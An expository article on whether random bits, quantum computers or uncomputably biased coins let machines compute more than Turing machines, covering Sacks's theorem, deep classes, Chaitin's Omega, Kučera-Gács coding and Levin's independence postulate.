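Listing is a more general task than deciding. If one program can list the members of a set and another can list the non-members, a third can decide whether an item belongs by running both and waiting for the item to appear. A program can list all the programs that halt by running every program in parallel and printing each one when it stops. No program can list all those that never halt. If coin tosses made it possible to list the programs that never halt, a machine could use both lists to solve the halting problem.

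De Leeuw and colleagues used two definitions of listing a set with random bits. Under the strict definition, the machine has a probability above zero of printing exactly that set. Under the loose definition, it prints each member with probability greater than one half and each non-member with probability at most one half. A machine can satisfy the loose definition even if it has zero probability of printing exactly the right set. For example, a machine could toss two coins for each whole number and print the number unless both land tails. It would print any given number with probability 3/4, but the probability that it prints all of them is zero.

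They proved that the two definitions are equivalent, and that if the probability of a 1 on the tape is a computable number, such as one half, an ordinary Turing machine can list any set that a machine with the tape can list. For the loose definition, a small change to the branch simulation proves this. The simulator prints an item once the probabilities of the branches that have printed it add up to more than one half, and then continues. Coin tosses therefore do not help a machine list the programs that never halt.

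The theorem concerns particular sets and sequences, and a machine that copies a tape of fair random bits prints a different sequence on each run. This answers Phillips's objection, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the paper, that this conclusion seems to be nonsense because such a tape is almost certainly uncomputable.

### Sacks's theorem and its proof

An oracle here is an infinite sequence of bits that a program may read, such as a record of endless coin tosses. In 1963 the American logician Gerald Sacks proved a theorem that Brattka and colleagues state as follows: if an infinite sequence q is computable from every oracle in some set of positive measure, then q is computable without any oracle.

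The theorem's conditions are weak. The set of useful oracles may have a probability of only one in a billion, and different oracles may need different programs. However, a single oracle has to supply every bit of q correctly. The guessing machine answers each question correctly with probability one half, so its probability of answering infinitely many correctly in one run is zero.

The proof begins by finding one program that works for many oracles. Each program computes q with some set of oracles, which may be empty. Programs can be numbered, so if all these sets had measure zero, their union would too, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore some program P computes q from every oracle in a set G whose measure m is greater than zero.

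The next step is to find a block of oracles, meaning all the sequences that begin with some finite string w, in which most oracles belong to G. By the definition of measure, we can cover G with non-overlapping blocks whose measures add up to less than 2m. If G filled at most half of every one of these blocks, its own measure would be less than m. So G fills more than half of at least one block. (Carl and Schlicht use a stronger tool, Lebesgue's density theorem, which provides blocks that are as nearly full as we like.)

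The last step is a majority vote within that block. We write a new program with the string w built in. To find the nth bit of q, it runs the branch simulation on P, fixing the first tosses to w and following every possible continuation. More than half of the oracles in the block give the correct bit, so the total for the correct bit eventually passes one half of the block, and the total for the wrong bit never can. The program repeats this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on to print q, so q is computable.

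For example, suppose a machine computes q only if its first ten tosses are 0110100110 and prints rubbish otherwise. Its chance of success is 1/1024, and a majority vote over all its branches would produce rubbish. But a program that behaves as if those ten tosses had occurred always computes q. Any finite sequence of lucky tosses can be written into a program like this. The proof shows that a suitable string w exists but does not give a method for finding it. Someone who did not know the ten lucky tosses could try all 1,024 possibilities and might not be able to recognise the right one. But q is still computable, because some program prints it, even if nobody knows which.

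By Sacks's theorem, the oracles from which a program could compute which programs halt have measure zero, so a machine that flips fair coins has probability zero of solving the halting problem. Carl and Schlicht take the theorem to refute a possible objection to the Church-Turing thesis, that a computer making random choices could compute a function no deterministic device can. As Hölzl and Porter stress, the theorem applies only to individual sequences, and random bits can help when a task has many acceptable answers.

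### Lucky sequences

Suppose a machine answers each case of the halting problem by tossing a coin. One infinite sequence of tosses would make every answer correct, and the laws of probability allow it. The branch simulation does not reproduce this success. For each case, the totals for yes and no both reach exactly one half, so the simulator never prints an answer.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the machine does not compute the halting function by the definition above. The probability that its first 100 answers are all correct is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the probability that every answer it gives is correct is zero.

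Some lucky sequences are harder to spot, such as one with the answers in every tenth place or one that spells out the digits of Chaitin's number Ω. Sacks's theorem covers all of these cases. Hölzl and Porter call a Martin-Löf random sequence "difference random" if it cannot be used to solve the halting problem, and fair tosses produce such a sequence with probability 1.

The lucky sequences can be dismissed because the whole set of them has probability zero. Each individual sequence also has probability zero, but one of them has to occur, so an individual sequence's zero probability would not be enough reason to dismiss it. Even after a million correct answers, the next toss is as likely to be wrong as right, so the user has no reason to trust the machine. A physical source that regularly supplied useful sequences would not be a source of independent fair tosses.

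### Quantum computers

A quantum computer does more than generate random bits, since its branches can cancel one another. But Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, described a quantum version of the Turing machine and concluded that it computes exactly the same functions on the whole numbers as an ordinary Turing machine.

Deutsch's machine has a finite processor and an endless row of memory bits. A configuration specifies the state of the processor, its position along the row, and the value of every bit. The state of the whole machine is a superposition of configurations, each with its own amplitude. Every step follows the same rule, which involves only the processor and one memory bit and moves the position by at most one place. Since the machine starts with finitely many configurations, it still has finitely many after any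 number of steps.

A Turing machine can keep a complete list of a quantum machine's configurations and their amplitudes. At each step, it replaces every configuration with those that can follow from it, multiplies the amplitudes along each path, and adds the amplitudes of paths that reach the same configuration.

A simulator has to add the amplitudes of all the paths to an outcome before squaring. For example, suppose a qubit starts as 0 and goes twice through the operation that turns amplitudes a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two paths lead back to 0, each with amplitude 1/2, so the amplitude of 0 is 1. Two paths lead to 1, with amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, so the amplitude of 1 is 0, and a measurement is certain to give 0. A simulator that squared each path's amplitude first would give each path a probability of 1/4 and wrongly predict that 0 and 1 are equally likely.

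Deutsch's machine has to signal when it has finished. The simulator finds the configurations that carry this signal, squares the magnitudes of their amplitudes, and adds up the squares for each answer. It stops when the probability of one answer exceeds one half. If the numbers in the machine's rule are computable, the simulator can calculate every amplitude as accurately as it needs to.

Collapse does not change this. If the quantum computer measures a qubit partway through a computation and uses the result to choose its next operation, the simulator calculates the probability of each outcome from the Born rule and follows each outcome as a separate branch. These branches are like those of a coin-tossing machine, with the Born probabilities as weights.

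A simulator with coins can instead sample one outcome. To imitate a measurement with probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, it tosses fair coins and reads the results as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It stops as soon as the digits determine whether the number is below 0.36, which takes two tosses on average, and reports "up" if it is below and "down" if it is above. The outcomes have the right probabilities, though they are not necessarily the ones a particular quantum computer would have produced. This meets Deutsch's standard, which counts two machines as equivalent if the probabilities of all their outputs agree. It is also enough for deciding questions, because a right answer with probability above one half in the original has the same probability in the copy.

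The argument depends on the rule for each step being finite and computable. The basic postulates of quantum theory allow any operation that preserves total probability, including ones with the answers to the halting problem built in. *The quantum measurement problem and physical reality* argues that if the amplitudes may be arbitrary numbers, there are as many quantum machines as there are functions from whole numbers to bits, which is far too many for programs to simulate them all.

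### Speed and computability

The simulations can be extremely slow. A machine that tosses 100 coins has about 10³⁰ branches, and 300 entangled qubits can need about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For qubits without entanglement, *Quantum computing, phase estimation and applications* (2008) gives a simulation whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of qubits. Random or quantum steps may therefore save a great deal of time. Shor's quantum algorithm, for instance, factors large numbers far faster than any known ordinary method. In 2015, Brattka and colleagues still listed as unanswered whether coin tosses alone ever save more than a modest amount of time. De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their theorem does not address the relative speed of machines on finite tasks. But a Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, so even an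 enormous saving of time does not let a machine decide more questions.

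## What random bits can produce that no deterministic program can

By Sacks's theorem, a machine that tosses coins has probability zero of printing any particular uncomputable sequence. But if a task accepts uncountably many sequences, the machine's chance of printing one of them can be positive. Logicians call a collection of sequences negligible if no probabilistic Turing machine has a positive chance of producing one of its members.

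The easiest such task is to print any uncomputable sequence, which a machine that prints its coin tosses does with probability 1.

Another task is to print an incompressible string of n bits for each length n. Every program fails at this once n is large enough, because the program and the number n together are a short description of its nth string. A machine can instead use its first n coin tosses as the string of length n. According to *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014), there is then a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵈ that no string in the list has a program more than d bits shorter than the string itself. For d = 10, this probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

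### A function that outgrows every computable function

Less obviously, coin flips can produce a function g that exceeds every computable function at infinitely many inputs. No computable function does this, since it would have to exceed itself. In *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, Rumyantsev and Shen (2013) use a puzzle about fireworks to explain Péter Gács's method for producing such a function.

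A shop sells fireworks, some of which may be duds. A customer can test a firework in the shop, which uses it up, or take one home untested. The customer wins by finding a dud in the shop or by taking home a good firework. A good strategy is to choose a random number k from 0 to 99, test k fireworks and take home the next one. Suppose the shopkeeper hands over K good fireworks before the first dud. If k is less than K, the customer takes home a good one, and if k is more than K, a test reveals the dud. The customer loses only if k = K, which happens with probability at most 1/100 whatever the shopkeeper does.

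Let f be a program that might not halt on every input. An input is a good firework if f halts on it. We want a machine that prints g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on, with g(n) > f(n) for some n if f halts on every input.

- To test f on input i, the machine runs f(i) and prints zeros as the next values of g while it waits. If f(i) never halts, g is zero from then on. This does no harm, because f does not compute a function on all the whole numbers. If f(i) halts, the machine goes on to the first input for which it has not yet printed a value of g.
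- To take f(i) home, the machine prints nothing until f(i) halts and then sets g(i) = f(i) + 1. It gets stuck only if f(i) never halts.

With k chosen as before, the machine gets stuck with probability at most 1/100. To handle all programs at once, it gives each program its own infinite set of inputs: the odd numbers for program 1, the numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4 for program 2, and so on. It plays all the games in parallel and draws k from a larger range for each later program, so that its chance of losing to program i is at most ε/2ⁱ. Its chance of losing at least one game is then at most ε, which can be as small as we like.

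If g exceeded some computable function at only finitely many inputs, we could raise that function at those inputs and get a computable function that g never exceeds. So g exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

Exceeding every computable function infinitely often is not enough for g to solve the halting problem. If g(n) were at least as large as the running time of every n-bit program that halts, we could decide whether an n-bit program halts by running it for g(n) steps. But the longest of these running times also grows faster than any computable function, so g can still be too small. A function that eventually stayed above every computable function would be much more informative. Logicians call the sequences from which such a function can be computed "high", and Hölzl and Porter list these among the negligible collections.

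Rumyantsev and Shen also prove that if a probabilistic machine succeeds at a task with probability exactly 1, and every wrong answer to the task is already wrong after finitely many bits, then some deterministic program succeeds too. The program builds its answer one bit at a time, choosing each bit so that the machine has a positive chance of printing the string so far. If the resulting sequence were wrong, some finite beginning of it would already be wrong, and the machine would have a positive chance of printing that beginning and failing. So although a machine with random bits can produce the list of incompressible strings with probability 99.9 per cent, it cannot do so with probability 1.

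Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is a practical example. An equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A game may have several, and the program may output any of them. Brattka and colleagues show that if the payoffs are real numbers supplied digit by digit, no deterministic program can find an equilibrium for every game, but a program with random bits has a positive chance of success on each game and detects any failure after a finite time. That chance can be arbitrarily small for some games. Repeating the computation does not raise it to a fixed level, because the program has to start printing digits before it can detect which runs will fail. The advantage depends on infinite inputs, since a deterministic program can find an equilibrium if the payoffs are whole numbers.

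### Completing Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if these axioms are consistent, there are sentences about whole numbers that they neither prove nor refute. A consistent completion of these axioms labels every such sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. The labels can be wrong. For example, a consistent completion may label as false the sentence that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

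No program can produce a consistent completion. The completion made up of the correct verdicts is a single uncomputable sequence, so Sacks's theorem rules out producing it with coins. But the theorem leaves open whether coins could produce one of the uncountably many other consistent completions. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that this seemed possible because coins can produce incompressible strings, which no program can, so they might also get around Gödel's theorem.

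Random choices can complete some axiom systems that no deterministic program can. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial system of this kind. Choosing one axiom at random from each of an endless list of pairs completes it with probability 99 per cent. Levin gives a similar example with square tiles whose coloured edges must match. Some finite sets of tiles can cover an infinite plane, but only in patterns that no deterministic program can generate. Random choices can generate a pattern for some of these sets but not for others.

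The logicians Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a machine using random bits has probability zero of producing a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic. The proof is easier to follow for an equivalent task, in which the machine must give a yes-or-no verdict for every program and every input. The verdict must match the program's answer if there is one, and can be either if the program never answers. A consistent completion supplies such verdicts because the axioms prove the sentence "program p answers yes on input x" whenever p answers yes, and refute it whenever p answers no.

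Suppose a probabilistic machine M attempts this task. We can write a program D that defeats M on 16 inputs. D contains M's code and, by a standard construction, its own text.

1. D follows all the branches of M, as in the branch simulation, and collects those that have given a verdict on all 16 of D's inputs.
2. It waits until the branches that agree with every answer it has given so far have a total probability of at least 1/8.
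3. It then picks an input it has not yet answered, finds which verdict the larger share of these branches gave, and answers the opposite. Branches with a total probability of at least 1/16 are now wrong.
4. It returns to step 2.

A branch that is wrong stays wrong, so D can carry out step 3 at most 16 times and never runs out of inputs. Eventually D waits in step 2 forever, so M has a probability below 1/8 of being right about all 16 inputs. A version of D with 2ᵏ⁺¹ inputs lowers this probability to below 1/2ᵏ. This holds for every k, so M has probability zero of being right about every input.

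### Deep classes

Bienvenu and Porter apply this argument to all probabilistic machines at once. They call a class of sequences deep if a program can calculate, for each k, a length n at which a universal probabilistic machine has at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of printing the first n bits of some member of the class. The same bound holds for any other probabilistic machine, up to a constant factor. The consistent completions of Peano arithmetic form a deep class.

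In the task of answering for programs, Levin's result shows that, for large n, a machine's chance of giving acceptable verdicts on every n-bit input is at most slightly more than 1/2ⁿ. A machine can come close to this limit by guessing how many of the n-bit inputs ever receive an answer, a number from 0 to 2ⁿ. It runs the programs in parallel until that many have answered, then gives arbitrary verdicts on the rest. If the guess is right, all the verdicts are acceptable. For 20-bit inputs, this method has about a one in a million chance of success.

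In another of Bienvenu and Porter's examples, the task is to name, for each n, a number below q(n) that differs from the output of the nth program, if it has one. A random guess fails at n with probability at most 1/q(n). If q(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹, the chance of failing at any n is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. They prove that, for a suitable numbering of programs and any computable q(n) that never decreases and grows without bound, random bits have a positive chance of succeeding if the sum of all the terms 1/q(n) is finite, while the task is deep if the sum is infinite. Random bits therefore help when q(n) = (n + 1)² but not when q(n) = n + 1.

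Coin flips are also limited in how many incompressible strings they can supply. Barmpalias and Zhang (2026), in *Dimensionality and randomness*, prove that a program can use any Martin-Löf random sequence to compute a set of incompressible strings that contains, for each n, at least n/(log n)² strings that share one length, which is at most n. If the required number is instead a computable function of n that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of n, the only random sequences that suffice are those that also solve the halting problem.

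Frank Stephan had proved a similar theorem about Peano arithmetic. If a program can compute a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic from a Martin-Löf random sequence, another program can solve the halting problem from the same sequence. Bienvenu and Porter extended this to every deep class. Random sequences that allow a program to do this exist, but fair coins have probability zero of producing one.

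### Chaitin's number

The best-known uncomputable number is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Coin tosses choose the program bit by bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so each halting program of n bits adds 1/2ⁿ to Ω.

Here is a small made-up example. Suppose the language has the two-bit programs 00 and 01 and the three-bit programs 100 and 101, and that all its longer programs begin with 11. Suppose also that someone tells us that the first three binary digits of Ω are 0.101. This means that Ω lies between 10/16 and 12/16. We run all the programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt:

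| Steps run | Program that halts | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 01 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| 40 | 1101 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 300 | 100 | 2/16 | 7/16 |
| 7,000 | 00 | 4/16 | 11/16 |

After 7,000 steps the total has passed 10/16 and we can stop. The only program of up to three bits still running is 101. If it halted, it would raise the total to 13/16, which is more than Ω can be, so it never halts. For any n, once the total reaches the number given by Ω's first n digits, any program of up to n bits that is still running will run forever. The wait grows faster than any computable function of n, so even the correct digits would soon be useless to a machine with limited time.

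Three coin tosses give the digits 101 with probability 1/8, and for programs of up to 100 bits the chance of tossing the right digits is 1/2¹⁰⁰. With the wrong digits 0.110, we would wait forever, because the total never reaches 12/16. With 0.010, also wrong, we would stop after nine steps and wrongly conclude that 00 and 100 never halt. We can't tell from the tosses which digits are right.

Ω is nevertheless Martin-Löf random. From its first n digits, a program can find every halting program of up to n bits, list their outputs and print a string that is not on the list. If a program much shorter than n bits could print those digits, the combined program would also be shorter than n bits, so its output would have to be on the list, a contradiction. The digits of Ω therefore have no pattern that a program could exploit, although Ω has an exact definition and no random process produced it.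 Greenberg (2013) notes in *Oberwolfach randomness and computing K-trivial sets* that a program with access to Ω can decide membership of any set whose members a program can list, such as the set of programs that halt. Random sequences typically don't make this possible, because the sequences from which a program can compute a given uncomputable set have measure zero.

### Random sequences with messages in them

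Ω is one example of a more general result. Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács independently proved in the 1980s that for every infinite sequence X, there is a Martin-Löf random sequence from which a program can compute X. X could be the record of which programs halt, or the truth values of all arithmetical sentences.

Their method encodes X in a random sequence. It uses a set P of Martin-Löf random sequences with positive measure, chosen so that a program can list, one by one, the finite strings with which no member of P begins. Suppose we have already written a string with which some members of P begin. A program can calculate a length at which at least two extensions of this string also begin members of P. To encode a 0, we write the first of these extensions in alphabetical order, and to encode a 1, we write the last. The decoder reads the extension and waits until the list has eliminated either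 every alternative before it, which means 0, or every alternative after it, which means 1. Both cannot happen, because at least two extensions are never eliminated.

The hidden message can be encoded with little extra room. According to *Limits of the Kucera-Gacs coding method* (2017), encoding n bits of X takes on the order of n log n extra bits with Kučera's method, which encodes one bit at a time, and √n log n with Gács's method, which encodes blocks of increasing length. For a million bits, that is roughly 20 million extra bits with Kučera's method and 20,000 with Gács's. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) states the theorem with a total of n bits plus an amount that becomes negligible in proportion to n.

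Whoever writes the random sequence must already know X, so the method cannot be used to find X. Sequences produced by coin tosses almost never contain such a message. A sequence is random relative to the halting problem if it passes every test that a program could carry out with a halting oracle. There are only countably many such tests, so fair tosses pass them all with probability 1. *Optimal redundancy in computations from random oracles* (Barmpalias 2016) points out that such a sequence cannot compute any uncomputable sequence that can be defined with a single unbounded quantifier, as in "program p halts after some number of steps".

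### Levin's claim about physical processes

Stephan's theorem covers only random sequences, so somebody might still obtain a consistent completion by other means. Gödel thought that mathematicians might settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question by recognising new axioms as evident. Obtaining a consistent completion would not necessarily solve the halting problem, because some completions do not contain enough information to do so.

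Levin therefore measures the information that two strings share, which is the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. Two copies of a string of 1,000 coin tosses share about 1,000 bits, while two separately tossed strings almost certainly share very few. Levin proved that processing a string with a program cannot increase the information it shares with a fixed target by more than a constant, and that adding random bits can do so only by luck, with a chance of about 1/2ᵏ of gaining k bits.

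Levin's main theorem is that any acceptable set of verdicts on all n-bit inputs shares nearly n bits of information with roughly the first n digits of Ω. This holds even for completions from which no program can compute Ω. To extract the digits, a program would also need the length of the shortest program that prints the verdicts, and no general method can find that length.

Levin then goes beyond mathematics and proposes an Independence Postulate. Under it, if an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and someone can locate a sequence Y in the physical world by following k bits of instructions, then X and Y share at most about n + k bits of information. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies this to an entire mathematical library. The library's address is short, so its contents have negligible information about the sequence of all arithmetical truths.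 The same reasoning would apply to a brain or a measuring device. *Set Theory in the Foundation of Math; Internal Classes and External Sets* (2022) rejects Gödel's hope and rules out a completion of any significant length "by formal or informal methods".

Unlike the theorem, the postulate is a claim about nature that nobody can prove. Levin argues that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind can create this sort of information. He grants that quantum amplitudes behave somewhat differently from probabilities but does not expect them to be an exception. He also admits that an elementary process with no further explanation might supply the information. The uncomputable law of collapse that Penrose proposes could be such a process, so the postulate contradicts Penrose's proposal without refuting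 it. If collapse is random and the Born probabilities are computable, the postulate is unnecessary, because a brain that used collapse would have probability zero of producing a consistent completion, by the theorem of Jockusch and Soare.

### Does randomness exceed Turing machines?

Random bits can produce some things that no deterministic program can, such as an uncomputable sequence or an endless supply of incompressible strings. They don't make any undecidable problem decidable, and they don't make possible every task with many acceptable answers, such as finding a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic. The advantage is limited to infinite outputs, because a program can contain any finite string.

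McGuinness (2026), in *Genuine Certifiable Randomness from a Black-Box*, uses the phrase in a stronger sense and says that the following task contradicts the Church-Turing thesis. A verifier chooses an angle, encodes it in the state of a single particle and sends the particle to a prover, who must estimate the angle. McGuinness proves that if the prover does not measure the particle, the mean squared error of the estimates is 1/2 on a suitable scale. The best measurement reduces it to 1/4. In an experiment on a single defect in a diamond, 120 rounds were enough to distinguish the results from those of a prover who made no measurement, with a false-alarm rate of about one in several million.

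The proof assumes that the prover's only information about the angle comes from the particle. Under that assumption, the error of 1/2 applies equally to a prover with unlimited coins, or even one who can compute uncomputable functions. Measuring reduces the error because it gives the prover data about the angle. A deterministic Turing machine given the same data could return the same estimate, so the experiment does not involve a function that a Turing machine fails to compute from the same input. The experiment also does not show that the outcomes lacked a deterministic cause, since Bohm's theory predicts the same results.

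McGuinness sums up the claim by saying that a deterministic Turing machine cannot "produce a random output", and concedes that this may look like a tautology. The claim is true of infinite outputs, but it has no bearing on which questions a machine can decide.

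## Quantum probabilities that are uncomputable numbers

The theorem of De Leeuw and colleagues holds only if the probability of a 1 on the machine's random tape is a computable number. If a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can calculate, the branch simulation fails, and a machine that tosses the coin may be able to decide questions that no Turing machine can. Quantum theory seems to permit such coins, since an amplitude may be any complex number of size at most 1. Any extra power would then come from the uncomputable amplitude, and how collapse selects each outcome would not matter as long as the outcomes are independent and follow the Born rule.

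Santos (1969), in *Probabilistic Turing machines and computability*, defined a machine whose table gives a probability for each possible next move. These probabilities could be any numbers from 0 to 1, not only those that fair coins produce (Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone, 2024, *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes*). Santos (1971), in *Computability by probabilistic Turing machines*, reported that "in some sense" such machines can compute any given function. The table is finite, but a single probability in it can have infinitely many digits, and these can encode the function's values. John Gill, whose 1970s papers shaped the usual definition of a probabilistic Turing machine, allowed only fair coins and remarked that machines with arbitrarily biased coins could simulate those of Santos.

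Ord and Kieu gave an elementary proof in *Using biased coins as oracles* (2004). They considered Santos's proof incomplete because it did not explain how to get the binary digits of a probability from an estimate of it, which needs some care.

### Reading the digits of a bias

A coin's bias, p, is its probability of landing heads. A bias can encode the halting problem if all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the nth binary digit of p is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. If programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and programs 2 and 5 do not, p begins 0.10110, so the coin lands heads a little over 68 per cent of the time. A machine can estimate p by tossing this coin many times and calculating the proportion of heads.

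Chebyshev's inequality gives the number of tosses it needs. After n tosses, the proportion of heads has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). By the inequality, the probability that this proportion differs from p by ε or more is at most the variance divided by ε². With ε = 1/2ᵏ, that probability is at most 2²ᵏ/(4n), so 2ʲ⁺²ᵏ⁻² tosses are enough to make it no larger than 1/2ʲ.

For j = 10, which allows an error about once in a thousand attempts, the cost at one toss per millisecond is as follows:

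| Accuracy of the estimate | Tosses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2¹⁰ | 2²⁸ (268 million) | 3.1 days |
| 1/2¹⁵ | 2³⁸ (275 billion) | 8.7 years |
| 1/2²⁰ | 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) | 8,900 years |
| 1/2³⁰ | 2⁶⁸ | 9.4 billion years |

Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound, and Hoeffding's sharper inequality reduces the 8,900 years to about 130. But under any analysis, each extra binary digit takes four times as many tosses, because the typical error of a proportion shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. Tossing the coin a million times faster would yield only ten more binary digits in the same time. These long running times don't affect the theorem, since a Turing machine also has unlimited time.

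An estimate very close to p can still have the wrong digits. In Ord and Kieu's example, an estimate of 0.01111111 is accurate to within 1/16, so the true value could be as low as 0.01101111 or as high as 0.10001111, which differ in each of their first three digits. To read digit l safely, the machine keeps improving its estimate until both a 0 and a 1 appear after digit l and no later than digit k, where 1/2ᵏ is the current accuracy. Any carry from a small correction then stops at the 0, and any borrowing stops at the 1, so digit l can't change.

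This wait ends with probability 1 unless the digits of p are all the same from some point on. In that case, the bias p encodes a computable set, which a Turing machine can decide without the coin.

To print every digit, the machine makes each estimate more reliable than the last. If the kth estimate has an error probability of at most 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ, which takes 2ʲ⁺³ᵏ⁻² tosses, the chance of any error is at most 1/2ʲ⁺¹ + 1/2ʲ⁺² + … = 1/2ʲ. The machine can therefore print the whole infinite sequence correctly with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. The same program works for every coin. With the halting coin it decides the halting problem, and with another coin it can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

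A coin of bias p gives a machine exactly the same power as an oracle that supplies the digits of p. We have just seen that a machine with the coin can find the digits, though it does so slowly. In the other direction, a machine with the digits can calculate the probability of each branch and simulate the branches without tossing anything, so the randomness itself adds no power.

Chaitin's Ω would be a more compact bias, since its first 20 binary digits could determine whether about a million programs halt, not just 20 programs. However, decoding Ω would take the machine an enormous amount of time.

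### Qubits as biased coins

Under the Born rule, a qubit's probability of giving "up" can be any number from 0 to 1. Ord and Kieu see an advantage in using this probability over other ways of extracting digits from nature. Quantum mechanics, and possibly a smallest length, would limit how finely anyone could measure the distance between two particles, for example. With a qubit, accuracy improves with the number of measurements, and no single measurement has to be especially fine.

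A qubit allows only one toss, however, because a second measurement repeats the first result. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved in 1982 that copying the qubit beforehand is impossible too. Quantum evolution acts on each part of a superposition separately. A device that turns up into up-up and down into down-down therefore turns a qubit with amplitudes a and b into a pair with amplitude a for up-up and b for down-down. Two true copies would have amplitudes a² for up-up, ab for up-down, ab for down-up and b² for down-down. The two states match only if a or b is zero, meaning the qubit was not in a superposition.

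An experimenter therefore needs many qubits, and no apparatus gives all of them exactly the same amplitude. Ord and Kieu prove that this variation need not matter if each qubit's bias, its probability of being measured "up", is drawn independently from a fixed distribution with mean μ. For example, if half the qubits have bias 0.3 and half have bias 0.5, the next measurement gives "up" with probability 0.4. In general the probability is μ, so the measurements behave exactly like tosses of a single coin of bias μ, and the machine can read the digits of μ without extra measurements.

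If there are only finitely many possible biases and μ is uncomputable, then at least one of the biases or their probabilities must be uncomputable. If there are infinitely many, each of these numbers may be computable even though no program can list them all.

Ord and Kieu also prove a version in which the nth coin has a rational bias within 1/2ⁿ of p. No single coin then has an uncomputable bias, and estimating p takes only four times as many tosses. But whoever supplies the coins has to know more and more digits of p.

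### Quantum computers with arbitrary amplitudes

Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved a matching result for quantum computers in 1997. They stored the answers in the angle through which a gate, an elementary operation on qubits, rotates a qubit's amplitudes. Nishimura and Yamakami, in *Polynomial Time Quantum Computation with Advice*, give a compact version of the method. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be +1 for each question whose answer is yes and −1 for each whose answer is no, and build a gate that rotates by the angle

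θ = 2π(h₁/8 + h₂/64 + h₃/512 + …).

The third answer can be read by applying the gate 64 times to a qubit that starts as 0. The total rotation is 2π(8h₁ + h₂ + h₃/8 + h₄/64 + …). The first two terms are whole turns and have no effect. The third is a rotation of π/4 in one direction or the other, and the remaining terms add up to at most π/28. A further rotation of π/4 brings the total close to π/2 if the answer is yes and close to 0 if it is no. A measurement then gives 1 for yes and 0 for no, correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time.

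The kth answer takes 8ᵏ⁻¹ applications of the gate. Any error in the angle grows with each application, so the tenth answer, which takes 134 million applications, needs an angle accurate to better than a billionth of a radian. The method poses the kth question as a string of 2ᵏ symbols, so the number of applications is an eighth of the cube of the input's length, which keeps the computation formally fast.

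According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the 1997 paper shows that fast quantum computers with arbitrary amplitudes can solve problems of every degree of unsolvability. *A Schematic Definition of Quantum Polynomial Time Computability* (2018) states that they can solve every yes-or-no problem, which is too strong. Nishimura and Yamakami prove that arbitrary amplitudes give a machine that must finish in polynomial time no more power than a hint of about (log n)³ bits that is the same for all inputs of length n. Such hints are too short to cover every problem, because there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to assign yes or no to the inputs of n bits. These machines solve spread-out versions of unsolvable problems, with one answer for each input length 2ᵏ.

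The limit exists because a short computation uses only the first digits of each amplitude. Bernstein and Vazirani (1997), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, proved that a quantum Turing machine running for T steps needs only on the order of log T bits of precision. Even 10³⁰ steps would use only roughly the first 100 bits. A machine with suitable rational amplitudes could therefore do whatever a machine with uncomputable amplitudes does in that time. Uncomputable amplitudes have an advantage only when the running time has no fixed limit, because no single choice of rational amplitudes would work for every running time.

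The extra power also depends on the sizes of the probabilities. Yamakami and Yao (1998), in *NQP = co-C=P*, considered machines for which the answer is yes whenever the probability of accepting is above zero, however small. Under that rule, fast quantum computers with arbitrary complex amplitudes can solve only the problems they could solve with rational amplitudes.

Quantum computing researchers usually define their machines in a way that excludes uncomputable amplitudes. Nishimura and Ozawa (2002), in *Computational Complexity of Uniform Quantum Circuit Families and Quantum Turing Machines*, allow arbitrary amplitudes in machines they study as mathematical objects. For machines that a universal quantum machine has to simulate, they allow only amplitudes that a program can approximate efficiently, because nobody could write down a complete description of the others. This convention is sensible,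 but it does not establish which amplitudes occur in nature.

### Biases that answer no question

Almost every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, so a bias drawn uniformly at random is uncomputable with probability 1. Ord and Kieu conclude that it is "very careless" to say that randomness adds nothing to a Turing machine. They have a point about coins with an uncomputable bias, though it does not apply to fair coins. Shagrir's objection to a machine that prints fair tosses does not hold here, because a machine that reads the bias of a fixed coin prints the same digits on every run, apart from a small chance of error. It can reliably tell whether the nth digit of the coin's bias is a 1, for any n, which no Turing machine can do.

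The binary digits of a uniformly random number behave like fair coin tosses, so by Sacks's theorem they have probability zero of helping to solve any uncomputable problem chosen beforehand. A machine that tosses fair coins therefore has probability zero of printing the digits of a coin bias that would let it solve such a problem.

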